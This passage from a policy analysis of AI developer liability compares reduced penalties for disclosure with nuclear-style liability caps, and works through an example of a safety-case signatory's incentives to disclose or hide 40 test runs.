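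They prefer a high penalty that the law reduces, but doesn't remove, for companies that monitor their staff and report what they find. An AI developer would always pay for the harm its model caused, plus a large penalty if it had skipped agreed tests or left a known gap off the list. Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about companies' existing incentives. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that a nuclear operator can reduce its liability by keeping good records of how it manages its risks. The experience of companies that admitted weaknesses under Sarbanes-Oxley is a reason to write the reduced penalty into law instead of relying on those incentives.

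Liability for catastrophes would still be limited by what the company could pay. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the amount insurers will cover. American law has capped nuclear operators' liability in this way since 1957, and Kierans and colleagues think a similar cap could persuade AI companies to accept strict documentation rules. The cap makes it more likely that victims receive something quickly, but someone else bears the losses above it.

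If the company pays for the harm, the signatory may not need to face outcome liability. If L is 0 in the example and the personal penalties for concealing results and skipping tests remain, she loses 1 by disclosing the 40 runs and 2.5 by hiding them. She loses 1.5 by skipping the test and 1.3 by running it and disclosing the results, so she still orders it. But if the company expects her disclosure to increase its own liability, it may threaten her bonus or her job. Once she would lose more than 2.5 at work by disclosing the runs, she is better off hiding them again. The company's discount for disclosure therefore has to be large enough that her managers also want the 40 runs in the safety case.
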